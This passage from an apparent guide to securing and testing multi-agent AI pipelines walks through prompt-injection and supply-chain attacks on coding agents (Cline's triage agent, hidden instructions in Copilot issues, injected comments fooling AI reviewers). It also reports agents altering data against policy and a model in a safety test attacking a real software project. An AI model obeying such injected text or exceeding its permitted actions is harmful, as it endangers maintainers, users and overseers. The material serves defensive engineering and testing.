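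Attackers also automate the search for such mistakes. In March 2026, an advisory on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list warned of an autonomous campaign, "hackerbot-claw", that was scanning public repositories for insecure workflows. InfoQ (2026) reports that two of its five successful attacks ran untrusted text as shell code, and the other three used a trigger that runs an outsider's code with access to the repository's secrets. One target was the scanner Trivy, and LiteLLM's build pipeline later ran a compromised version of it.

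### Which control stops which step

| Control | What it would have stopped | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No shell or file editing for the triage agent | Cline: running the attacker's package | Misleading replies to issues |
| Read access to one repository only | GitLost: reading the private file | Leaks of anything secret in that repository |
| Strangers' text passed to scripts as data | September campaign: running the hidden command | Prompt injection |
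| No cache in release jobs | Cline: moving from triage to the nightly job | Theft of the triage job's own API key |
| Separate publishing identity for nightly versions | Cline: using a nightly token on production users | Malicious nightly versions |
| Credentials that expire within minutes | Cline: using an old token on February 17 | Publishing while the release job runs |
| Human approval before the credential exists | Cline: publishing without a maintainer | Tampering that the approver doesn't notice |

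Taking away a triage agent's shell is better than relying on the model to refuse malicious instructions. Newer models may resist a malicious issue title more often than Opus 4.5 did, but an attacker can easily open many issues. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 issues succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A triage agent can do most of its job by choosing one label from a fixed list, and ordinary code can check that the label is on the list before applying it. Cline removed its triage agent entirely and says that any successor will be read-only, with no shell.

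The rule about caches also applies to build pipelines without agents. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, adnanthekhan describes a similar route into Angular, Google's web framework. It started with ordinary script injection in a less important repository and used cache poisoning to reach the main one. Google has since fixed the flaw. Without a cache, a release build takes a few minutes longer because it has to download its libraries again, but that delay is acceptable for a job that holds publishing credentials.

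Nightly and production releases need separate identities at the registry. Storing the nightly and production tokens under different names in GitHub would not have helped Cline, because either token could publish to all users. Khan recommends publishing nightly versions under a different package or extension name, from an account with no rights over the production package or extension.

Long-lived credentials are a problem even when no agent or workflow is at fault, because attackers can collect them elsewhere and use them months later. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) tracked a campaign that used stolen GitHub tokens from more than 850 accounts to plant secret-stealing workflows on over 13,500 branches. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) describes another campaign, GhostAction, which probably also began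 with leaked tokens.

In the Gheist campaign, the planted workflow printed the secrets into its own log, and the attacker downloaded the log through GitHub. GitHub hides secrets in logs only if they appear in their exact form, so the workflow encoded them first. A firewall would not have stopped the theft, because the data never went to an unfamiliar address. Since July 28, 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories for approval, according to IntelFusions' *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (2026). This blocked the campaign in public repositories, but the attackers succeeded in private ones.

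Cline's npm releases no longer use a stored token. Instead, GitHub confirms the release workflow's identity to npm, which then gives the workflow temporary permission to publish. Had this been in place, a token stolen in early February would have been useless on February 17. But an attacker running code inside the release job can use the temporary permission immediately, as happened at TanStack, so the rule about caches is still needed with short-lived credentials.

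A team with long-lived tokens also has to be able to revoke them. Cline now confirms a revocation by testing the old credential instead of trusting a management page. The shop could do the same with a short script that tries each revoked token and raises an alarm if any is accepted.

Cline already required a maintainer's approval for its production release workflow. The intruder bypassed that workflow because npm accepted a package from anyone with a valid token. Approval is only effective if the release job gets permission to publish after a named person approves, and if no other token can publish.

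An approver also needs to be able to see what they are approving. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, adnanthekhan found that a maintainer who assigned an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent could not see malicious instructions hidden in the issue, even by requesting its raw text from GitHub. In that case, approving the request gave no protection. Reviewing the agent's change would have been more useful, because the malicious code had to appear there.

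### AI reviewers as merge checks

An agent that reviews code is also exposed to hostile text, but it can catch flaws that people miss, since people often don't read changes closely. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that the company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that reviewers only skimmed many pull requests.

Anthropic's Code Review runs several agents in parallel on the change and the code around it, each looking for a different kind of problem. According to Anthropic, a further step checks the suspected problems against how the code behaves to remove false alarms, and the tool posts the remaining problems as comments on the relevant lines.

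*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two more agents that the company added in November 2026, when it named the set Claude Ship. PR Steward repairs failing checks and responds to review comments, but it can't approve or merge. Claude Approvals can approve a change if a policy file in the repository allows it.

An integration announced by early December brings Claude Security, Anthropic's vulnerability scanner, into GitHub Actions. According to Smith (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, it detects vulnerabilities and suggests fixes in the pull request itself. Anthropic's *Claude Security* says that a person must review and approve every patch, and that the scanner follows data across files and repositories, which helps it find flaws that rule-based scanners miss.

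Cline's flaw was partly of this kind, because the danger came from a cache shared by the triage and nightly workflows, which were in separate files. A scanner that analyzes both files together might have detected it. The nightly token's ability to publish production releases would have been harder to detect, because the registries set that rule and no file in the repository stated it.

There is little evidence on how well AI review works. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that developers later reverted fell by more than 40%, according to Anthropic figures that Pogorelec cites. This suggests that faster merging didn't cause more obvious breakage. But automated review was one part of a larger process, there was no comparison group, and reverts are a poor measure of security because developers don't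 revert vulnerabilities they haven't found. Anthropic itself warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and vulnerabilities, as Kobie (2026) notes in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

An AI reviewer has to read code that an attacker may have written. The attacker could write in a comment that the security team has already checked a function. Anthropic warns that its open-source security-review action is not hardened against prompt injection and should only be used on trusted pull requests. It recommends that a maintainer approve every outside contribution before the action runs. The warning covers only that action. The newer products may be more resistant to prompt injection, but they also read code that strangers can write.

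The damage a fooled AI reviewer can do depends on its authority. If it can only raise objections, a successful injection suppresses a warning, but the change still faces the same scanners, tests and human reviewer. The same injection gets the attacker's code merged if the AI reviewer can approve changes by itself. The shop should therefore let an AI reviewer block any merge but approve only changes that could do little harm, such as spelling corrections in the developer documentation.

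A second person is useful in code review because they may notice what the author missed. Using the same model to write, review and approve code weakens this check further, because the model can miss the same problem at each step. A reviewing model from a different supplier may help, although it can also make the same mistakes.

Anthropic's *Claude Ship* lets a team require approval from named people for changes to sensitive code. The shop should require this for the workflow files, the publishing settings, the refund tool, and every prompt and tool description. It should also require it for the approval policy, since anyone who can get an automatic approval to loosen the policy can then merge whatever they like.

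Anthropic advises teams to start Claude Approvals in observe mode, where it posts its decisions without approving anything, and to enforce the decisions once they match those of the human reviewers. This is a sensible way to find ordinary errors, but it reveals little about how the tool handles attacks, because a normal month of pull requests may not contain one. Even if Claude Approvals agreed with the shop's staff on 300 out of 300 honest changes, the shop would still have to test it by writing hostile changes and submitting them to a test copy of the repository.

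## Behavioural test suites

Code review examines the text of a change, but the online shop has to run its agent pipeline to find out how a new sentence in the action agent's prompt affects refunds. A behavioural test suite is a set of scenarios for doing this. Each scenario has an input, a starting state and the properties that the behaviour must have. In the kettle scenario, the input is the customer's message, and the starting state is an order database with one $60 kettle in it, plus saved copies of the web pages. One required property is that the customer gets a single refund of $60.

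A run is one execution of the pipeline on a scenario. Because model output varies, the suite has to repeat each scenario several times.

### Four layers of tests

| Layer | Example at the shop | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of tools | Request $600 from the refund tool for a $60 order | Errors in ordinary code | An agent that refunds the wrong order |
| Contract tests of messages | Check that every claim in the research summary has a source address | Missing or renamed fields | False claims in the right format |
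| Scenarios for one agent | Give the action agent a fixed summary and check what it does | Effects of a new prompt or model on that agent | Problems with summaries unlike the fixed one |
| Scenarios for the whole chain | Send the kettle message and check the refund and the email | Failures in hand-overs between agents | Rare cases, because each run is slow and costly |

Unit tests call no model and give the same result every time, so the build pipeline can run all of them on every commit.

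Contract tests come from ordinary software, where two programs that exchange messages agree on a format and each team tests its own program against it. Agents that send each other free text have no format to test, so the shop would first have to make the research agent fill in fixed fields, such as the claim, the address of the source and whether the source is the maker. Ordinary code can then check those fields. The test fails at once if a prompt edit stops the research agent from giving its sources, but it still passes an invented recall with a plausible address.

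A scenario that tests one agent replaces everything around that agent with fixed inputs, so a failure is easy to locate. But fixed copies of the research agent's summaries gradually stop resembling its real ones, because the shop keeps changing that agent.

Whole-chain scenarios are necessary because parts that pass alone can still fail together. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Maiorano (2026) tested a commercial chat product made of several agents. He used a bank of questions, short conversations with follow-up questions written by a model, and simulated customers with a goal and limited patience. A simulated customer might ask which option scored highest and then ask the product to apply it. The product would answer the question correctly but then tell the customer to look in the settings instead of applying the option. This happened in 23% of the scenarios that combined research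 with an action, and a test of the first answer alone would have missed it.

When Maiorano ran his layers together, their response-quality scores were almost uncorrelated (between −0.15 and 0.14), and over three months some correlations were negative. Doing well in one layer therefore didn't predict doing well in another. However, this evidence comes from one product, and judge models gave the scores, so noise in the judging could partly explain the low correlations.

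Teams tend to write scenarios for the requests they expect. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered security, performance and other requirements beyond the basic function. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists risks that can serve as a checklist: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy leaks, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. For the shop, out-of-scope advice might mean telling a customer how to repair the kettle's wiring. The suite also needs scenarios with planted instructions and errors that spread between agents.

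### Checking the final state and the trace

The most reliable way to check a run is to inspect the resulting data. After the kettle scenario, a short program can confirm that the refund table has exactly one new row, with the right order number, a $60 amount and the customer's original card. The program should also confirm that nothing else in the database changed, since an agent could issue the correct refund but also cancel another order.

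A run can end in the correct state even when the process was bad. If the action agent guessed the number correctly without looking up the order, the database would look fine. To catch such cases, the shop needs rules that check the trace, the linked record of every model call, tool call and hand-over in the run. One rule could require an order lookup before any refund, and another could forbid web searches that contain a customer's address. Huo and colleagues observe that developers often look at traces while debugging but rarely turn what they looked for into automated tests.

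Tests can also check some properties of the written reply exactly. Maiorano's test software extracts the numbers from an answer and compares them with the values in the database. The shop could do the same with the amount in the email, and fail any run in which the email promises a refund that doesn't exist.

Ordinary code can't check some things, such as whether the research summary is faithful to the maker's recall page. Teams use human reviewers for these checks, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so they mostly label samples and settle unclear cases.

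### Judge models can miss forbidden actions

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared these methods on 2,160 simulated conversations between customers and airline or retail agents. The benchmark, tau2-bench, defines a correct final state for every task. A judge model (GPT-4.1 mini) read each transcript and passed or failed it. When given the same transcript twice, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the final-state check in only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the final-state check failed.

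Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. In 11 of them, the agent had changed data when the policy required it to refuse. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document, including one that ended politely after the agent cancelled an ineligible reservation. Im also tried two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the policy, the strongest judge passed 6 of the 11. With it, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

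A simple rule also caught all 11. It compares whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the trace recorded one. This is partly true by definition, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if the trace showed an unexpected change. Still, the rule needed little information to catch errors that the judges missed. Someone has to mark in advance which scenarios should change data, and the rule would pass a $600 refund where the customer was owed $60.

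*BabelJudge* (2026) lists more weaknesses to test for when a judge compares two runs. The judge may favour the longer run, or miss a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a wrong argument. Missing a wrong argument is the most serious of these for refunds.

Other studies found much better judges. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 941 decisions about agents' work, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between a person and a judge that had notes listing what the agent should achieve. That judge was GPT-4.1, so a strong model doesn't fully explain the better agreement. In both studies the judge checked specific items, while Im's judges decided whether an entire conversation had succeeded. The tasks also differed, so the comparison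 only suggests that narrow questions work better. The shop should ask its judge whether the summary attributes the recall to the maker's page, and use exact checks for the refund itself.

### Calibrating a judge against human labels

Calibration means measuring how often a judge is wrong. The team draws a random sample of runs, has two people label each one without seeing the judge's verdict, and settles their disagreements. It then calculates the share of good runs the judge passes (t) and the share of faulty runs it passes (f).

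The team needs both numbers, because a useless judge can have high overall agreement. If 95% of runs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the reviewers 95% of the time. Im found a similar case, in which always answering "yes" to whether agents had followed policy would have matched the human labels in an estimated 69% of conversations. None of the four automated methods did better. The two human labellers also found this question hard, with a kappa of only 0.31 after they had met to align their criteria. If the shop's reviewers disagree that much about its refund policy, the shop should rewrite the policy before tuning the judge.

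If p is the true share of good runs, the judge's pass rate q is

q = t·p + f·(1 − p)

and therefore

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of good runs and 30% of faulty ones. If it passes 82% of all runs, the true share of good runs is (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 80%.

This correction works only while t and f stay the same, and a new release can change them. Suppose the version in service (the baseline) and its proposed replacement (the candidate) both get 80% of runs right, but the candidate writes more confident emails, so the judge now passes 50% of its faulty runs. The judge's pass rate rises from 82% to 86%, a false improvement of four points. Correcting with the old values of t and f increases the false improvement to about six points, because the candidate then appears to get 86.2% of runs right.

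Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found large errors of this kind in real data. Judge models graded code from 35 publicly submitted versions of a coding agent, and their grades were checked against the results of the software's tests. Across 20 pairs of successive versions, reusing the old version's calibration raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The judges also accepted more of the failed code from more capable agents, perhaps because those agents' mistakes are more convincing. On a customer-service benchmark, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that had no effect on the outcome.

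*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a team can't in general apply a judge's error rates for one agent to another, and recommends auditing a random sample. The shop should therefore label fresh runs of both the baseline and the candidate on the same scenarios. A judge replaces little of this labelling. Li found that adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the uncertainty in the comparison by only 5%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that misjudging 10% to 15% of runs can substantially change how agents rank, so even a fairly accurate judge can mislead when versions perform similarly.

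### Metamorphic and mutation tests

A metamorphic test changes something in the input that shouldn't affect the outcome and checks that the outcome stays the same. This makes it possible to test scenarios where nobody knows the right answer, which is often the case. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes a framework for testing agents, gives the example of reordering the documents that an agent retrieves. The shop could reverse the order of the research agent's search results. If customers get a refund much more often when the forum thread comes first, the agent is probably giving too much weight to whatever it reads first. Results vary between runs anyway, so the shop has to run both orders repeatedly and compare the refund rates.

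Metamorphic tests miss errors that affect both versions of the input equally. An agent that refunds everybody would pass this one.

Mutation tests check the suite itself. The team deliberately puts a fault, called a mutant, into the pipeline and sees whether any test fails. Each of Bhardwaj's mutants changes either the prompt, the tools, the model or the material in the model's context. For example, the shop could delete the sentence that makes the action agent ask for a photograph when no recall has been confirmed. If every scenario still passes, none of them tests the photograph rule.

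In Bhardwaj's terms, a suite kills a mutant if a scenario's verdict changes, its pass rate shifts significantly, or the distribution of outputs changes measurably. The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. Replacing "ask for a photograph" with "request a photograph" probably produces an equivalent mutant.

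No general procedure can identify equivalent mutants, so Bhardwaj presumes a mutant equivalent if many runs show no significant difference. This is risky if the runs come from the suite under test. A suite with no scenario about photographs would show no difference after the deletion, so the mutant would be excluded and the score would not reflect the gap. A person should review the surviving mutants before excluding them.

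Mutation testing also takes many runs. Running 20 mutants ten times on each of 50 scenarios takes 10,000 runs, so mutation testing suits an occasional review of the suite better than a check on every commit.

### Tool coverage and path coverage

Coverage measures how much of a product the tests exercise. For ordinary code, it is usually the share of lines or branches that run during the tests. These measures reveal little about an agent, whose decisions mostly happen inside the model. Bhardwaj defines several replacements, of which tool coverage is the simplest:

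tool coverage = tools called in at least one run / tools available

The shop's agents have five tools, and the kettle scenario uses them all. A single successful run gives 100% tool coverage even though it does not test an expired warranty, a missing order or a customer who has already had a refund. Bhardwaj acknowledges that tool coverage does not measure how an agent uses a tool, and adds a separate measure for extreme argument values.

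Path coverage is more demanding. A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in a run, and

path coverage = distinct paths observed / estimated number of possible paths

Nobody can list every path an agent might take, so Bhardwaj borrows a method from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from the numbers seen only once or twice. If tests find d distinct paths, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is d + f₁² / (2f₂). With 40 paths, 12 seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimate is 40 + 144/12 = 52, and path coverage is 40/52, or 77%. Coverage can fall when a test finds a new path, because a path seen only once suggests that more remain undiscovered.

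Path coverage still leaves out the arguments. Refunding $60 and refunding $600 follow the same path, as do refunding the right customer and refunding the wrong one. Neither measure depends on whether the suite checks the result properly, so a suite with no checks could score 100%. Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for when a suite is thorough enough. High coverage is weak evidence that a suite would catch a fault, although low coverage is a good reason to write more scenarios.

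### Turning incidents into tests

Real failures make good test scenarios because they include combinations that nobody thought of. But they are hard to reproduce, because repeating the same request may produce different model output or retrieve a web page that has changed.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, September 2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run, since these are the points where a repeat could turn out differently. For each one, it saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. A developer can then replay the run, using recorded outputs for some of these points and running others live with new code. The paper calls this cut-point replay.

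In one of the six recorded failures, the refund amount came from the order number. Suppose the shop's action agent requested a refund of $4,127 on order 4127 when the refund tool had no cap. To test a new cap, the developer replays the model's faulty request from the recording and runs the new refund tool live against a test database. The test passes only if the tool refuses the request. The test calls no model and takes milliseconds, so it can run on every commit.

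The other five failures were a payment in the wrong currency, a sum of money misread as a number of shares, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In all six cases, the tests failed the faulty code and passed both the fix and a harmless edit. Chawla and Koul then made 192 mutants of the fixed tools. Cut-point tests killed 51, while tests that took every response from the recording killed none, because they never ran the tool. Most surviving mutants made no difference on the recorded input, and none let the recorded unsafe action through.

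These results show that the mechanism works on small examples. The authors wrote the failures, fixes and checks together, each agent had only three steps, and a fixed program replaced the model. Chronicle therefore hasn't been shown to reproduce failures with a real, varying model, or in a pipeline with loops and several agents. It raises an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording, but it can miss a change in the order of steps.

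Cut-point replay is also less suited to some fixes, such as correcting the shop's refund error by editing the action agent's prompt. The model then has to run live, and one success is weak evidence that the fix works, so the team should save the incident as an ordinary scenario and run it repeatedly. In either case, the recording may contain the customer's name, address and order history. Chronicle redacts sensitive values before saving, which is safer than removing them from a repository afterwards.

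### Choosing which scenarios to run first

A suite that grows with every incident becomes expensive to run. Costs vary widely. Im's 2,160 conversations, with older models, cost about $88 including the judging, or about 4 cents each, while Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15. A team that commits changes many times a day may want to run only the scenarios most likely to fail on each commit and leave the rest for the release candidate.

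*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) ranks groups of tests by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them after a change to the prompt or the model. It first groups tests on which the agent behaves similarly and nearly always passes or nearly always fails. After the change, it runs one to four tests from each group and compares the new logs with the old ones to rank the groups.

CASPER was tested on a coding agent with 500 programming issues, two changes of model and two changes of prompt. It did 7.7% to 49.5% better than random order at placing the worsened groups early in the ranking, and it generally did better with more tests per group. But random order was the only ranking it was compared with, and the figures come from the best of twelve variants for each change, which overstates its advantage. Many of its signals, such as whether the agent keeps editing the same file,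 apply only to coding, so the shop would have to find its own.

The same experiments show why a team shouldn't rely on the overall pass rate. One prompt change raised the share of solved issues from 37.8% to 62.4%, yet results got worse in 12 of 60 groups of issues. Some of those declines are probably due to chance, because many groups contained only five issues and the researchers counted any increase in failures as a decline.

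The component manifest is a simpler starting point. If only the reply model's prompt has changed, the shop can begin with the scenarios for that agent and for the whole chain. It should still run every scenario before release, because prompt edits can have surprising effects. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added generic rules to the prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's passes on a test of answering from documents with citations fell from 26 to 9 out of 30.

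### Stale and overfitted suites

A scenario goes stale when the product or its rules change and the scenario doesn't. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a scenario that expects a refund on day 20 will fail a correct release. Programmers who see several false alarms like this start to ignore failures. Recording the policy version in each scenario helps because the team can then find every scenario that needs review when the policy changes. The suite also has to be updated as customers ask about different things. Researchers have studied such changes over time much less than behaviour at a single moment. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and only 14 were mainly about changes over time.

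Overfitting happens when a team improves the test results without improving the product as much. A developer who sees the kettle scenario fail might add a sentence about leaking kettles to the prompt. The scenario would then pass, but customers with leaking coffee machines would be no better off. Maiorano's product passed about 57% of simulated-customer scenarios before two weeks of targeted fixes and 70% after. The same simulator guided the fixes and measured the improvement, so the gain for real customers may have been smaller.

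Held-out scenarios help reveal overfitting. The shop could keep a fifth of its scenarios where developers can't read them, run them only on release candidates, and report only the total. If the pass rate on the visible scenarios rises from 85% to 97% while the held-out rate stays near 84%, most of the fixes probably don't carry over to new cases. Once the team opens a held-out scenario to diagnose a failure, it should move that scenario to the visible set and replace it with a new one, perhaps based on a recent conversation with the personal data removed. A team that rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches a set of human labels also has to measure the judge's accuracy on other labels.

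### Isolating the test environment

Testing an agent may cause real harm if the agent can reach real systems. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model with internet access took hostile actions against a real software project outside the test. The institute said no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. A warning in the prompt therefore cannot replace limits on what the agent can reach.

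If the shop ran the kettle scenario 200 times with the live refund tool, it would send out $12,000, and the reply model might email real customers about refunds they never requested. So the test environment needs its own order database, a simulated payment service, and fake customers whose email addresses belong to the shop. Its credentials should have no rights in production, so that a wrong setting produces an error instead of a payment.

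The network should block every connection by default and allow only the model suppliers' endpoints and the simulated services. The research agent can read the saved web pages. If a few tests need the live web, the shop should run them separately, with tools that can fetch pages but can't submit forms, create accounts or send messages. Ordinary code outside the agent has to enforce these restrictions, because an agent that can edit its own network settings isn't isolated.

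Each run should start from a fresh copy of the database and an empty agent memory. Otherwise a refund from one run could make the next run refuse a valid request, and the team would waste time looking for a fault in the prompt.

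## Testing for errors and attacks that spread between agents

If each step in a chain succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability 0.98^n, which is 90.4% for 5 steps and 66.8% for 20. The kettle case takes eleven model calls, so under these assumptions the online shop's agent pipeline would have an 80% chance of handling it correctly.

The formula is useful for showing that small error rates add up. But real agent pipelines can do better or worse than it predicts, because their failures aren't independent, some steps correct earlier mistakes, and an agent's success rate depends on its input.

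### Why the real figure can be higher or lower

The shop's screening model, router and action agent all run on supplier A's models, so a customer's message that confuses one of them will probably confuse the others too. If each step in a 20-step chain succeeds on 98% of messages, the whole chain can succeed on anywhere from 60% to 98%, depending on how much the failures overlap. The rate is 98% if every step fails on the same messages, and 60% if each step fails on different ones.

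Correlated failures raise the chance that every step in a pipeline succeeds, but they also make agents less likely to catch each other's mistakes. Two independent reviewers that each miss 2% of faults will both miss only 0.04%. If both use the same model, they may both miss nearly 2%.

Shared inputs can have the same effect as shared models. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that sent requests to two services, A and B. To complete all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents in a group ran on the model Sol and saw the same number in their prompts, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A and completed six jobs. The other seven groups sent almost nothing to A and did worse. When the agents in each group saw different numbers, the total share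 of requests to A hardly changed, but nine groups completed all eight jobs.

Checks can catch failed steps so that they can be retried. If each attempt at a step succeeds 98% of the time, and a check catches half of the failures and has them retried once, the success rate per step rises to almost 99%. A 20-step chain then succeeds 81% of the time instead of 66.8%, assuming that the check never rejects good work.

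The 98% may also be wrong, because a team usually measures an agent's success rate on clean inputs, but in the chain the agent's inputs include other agents' mistakes.

### How far errors spread in experiments

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in teams of agents that answered questions using several Wikipedia articles. They tested six arrangements of agents with three Qwen models. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did.

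The largest model was the most accurate when no agent received an error, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when every agent received one. At the shop, a mistake in material that the orchestrator gives to all the agents is therefore likely to do more damage than a mistake on one web page. The average loss was small when an error entered at a single point, but this may not hold for refunds, because the action agent can't get the research agent's information from any other source.

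Yu and colleagues also measured how each agent responded to errors in its input and used this to predict how errors would spread through the whole arrangement of agents. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the arrangement. Their method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, so it is more useful for choosing which hand-overs to test first than for estimating a failure rate.

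Other experiments measured how many agents adopt an error. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a planted error reached every agent in five of six frameworks, including some with reviewer agents. An error can reach every agent without changing the final answer, so this result is compatible with the small losses Yu and colleagues found.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, all with the same tools, prompts and token budgets. When an orchestrator or other agents checked the work, factual errors were 22.7% lower on average than for a single agent. When agents worked separately without checks, errors were 4.6% higher.

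Kim and colleagues also report that errors in the agents' traces multiplied by a factor of 17.2 without checks and 4.4 with a central orchestrator. Failure rates differed much less, at 53% of tasks for single agents, 63% for teams without checks and 54% for teams with a central orchestrator. The error multiplication factor didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis included properties such as efficiency.

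### What goes wrong in recorded runs

The usual starting point for classifying these failures is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks and has 14 types of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). They fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives short definitions of many of them. Five types suggest scenarios for the shop:

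| Failure | Example at the shop | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | The action agent refunds the wrong order after the customer has corrected the number | Send a correction halfway through |
| Conflicting roles | The research agent promises a refund | Ask the research agent for a decision |
| Withheld information | The summary omits that the recall covers only one colour | Save a recall page with an exception |
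| Missing verification | The reply model confirms a refund that the tool refused | Make the refund tool return an error |
| Early stopping | The customer gets an answer about the recall but no refund | Send a message with two requests |

MAST's percentages are a poor guide to which failures to test first. *Maat* (2026) points out that they have changed between revisions, and they are based on runs from 2025 or earlier.

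A check that wrongly approves bad output is a particularly strong sign of a failed run. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), this happened in 66% of one model's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For two other models, the figures were 83% against 43% and 94% against 50%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier agents had found any real evidence, and another in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

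*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and had separate files and tools, and identified 20 types of failure. Some agents submitted their work before other agents had replied. Some reported that a document had not been provided, although an agent they hadn't contacted had it.

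No agent in these runs fetched a source again to check another agent's factual claim. The shop's agents all work for one company, but the action agent has no web access and similarly depends on the research agent. If the shop wants the recall page checked, it has to build that check into the pipeline.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes MAST's conclusion that better models won't be enough, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. Newer experiments with Claude models support this.

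### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group sometimes leave a problem for someone else to solve, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this too. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. The researchers tested five models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

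One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence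 of how safely a team will act.

To find the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. Claude recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data and whether any had seen the program miss sepsis cases. For agents that had seen the problem, Claude recorded whether they tried to fix it, said that someone else should, or argued that it didn't need fixing. Claude had to support each finding with a quotation from the transcript.

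Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovering and fixing problems, the gap fell to 3.9 points, so these behaviours explained 84% of it. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. Sonnet also had each run's result before it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its findings. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

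Reviews by dedicated reviewers, other programmers or the manager did not reliably close the gap. Telling the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system didn't fix this, and neither did making every programmer personally responsible for safety or requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task.

Naming one of the eight programmers as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. This raised the average sepsis score by 26.4 points over the ordinary team, although the effect varied between models. In another arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work and shared it with every programmer. This raised the score by 15.2 points but didn't lead to more testing or discovery. Srinivasan and colleagues infer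 that the specification made the programmers' individual decisions more cautious.

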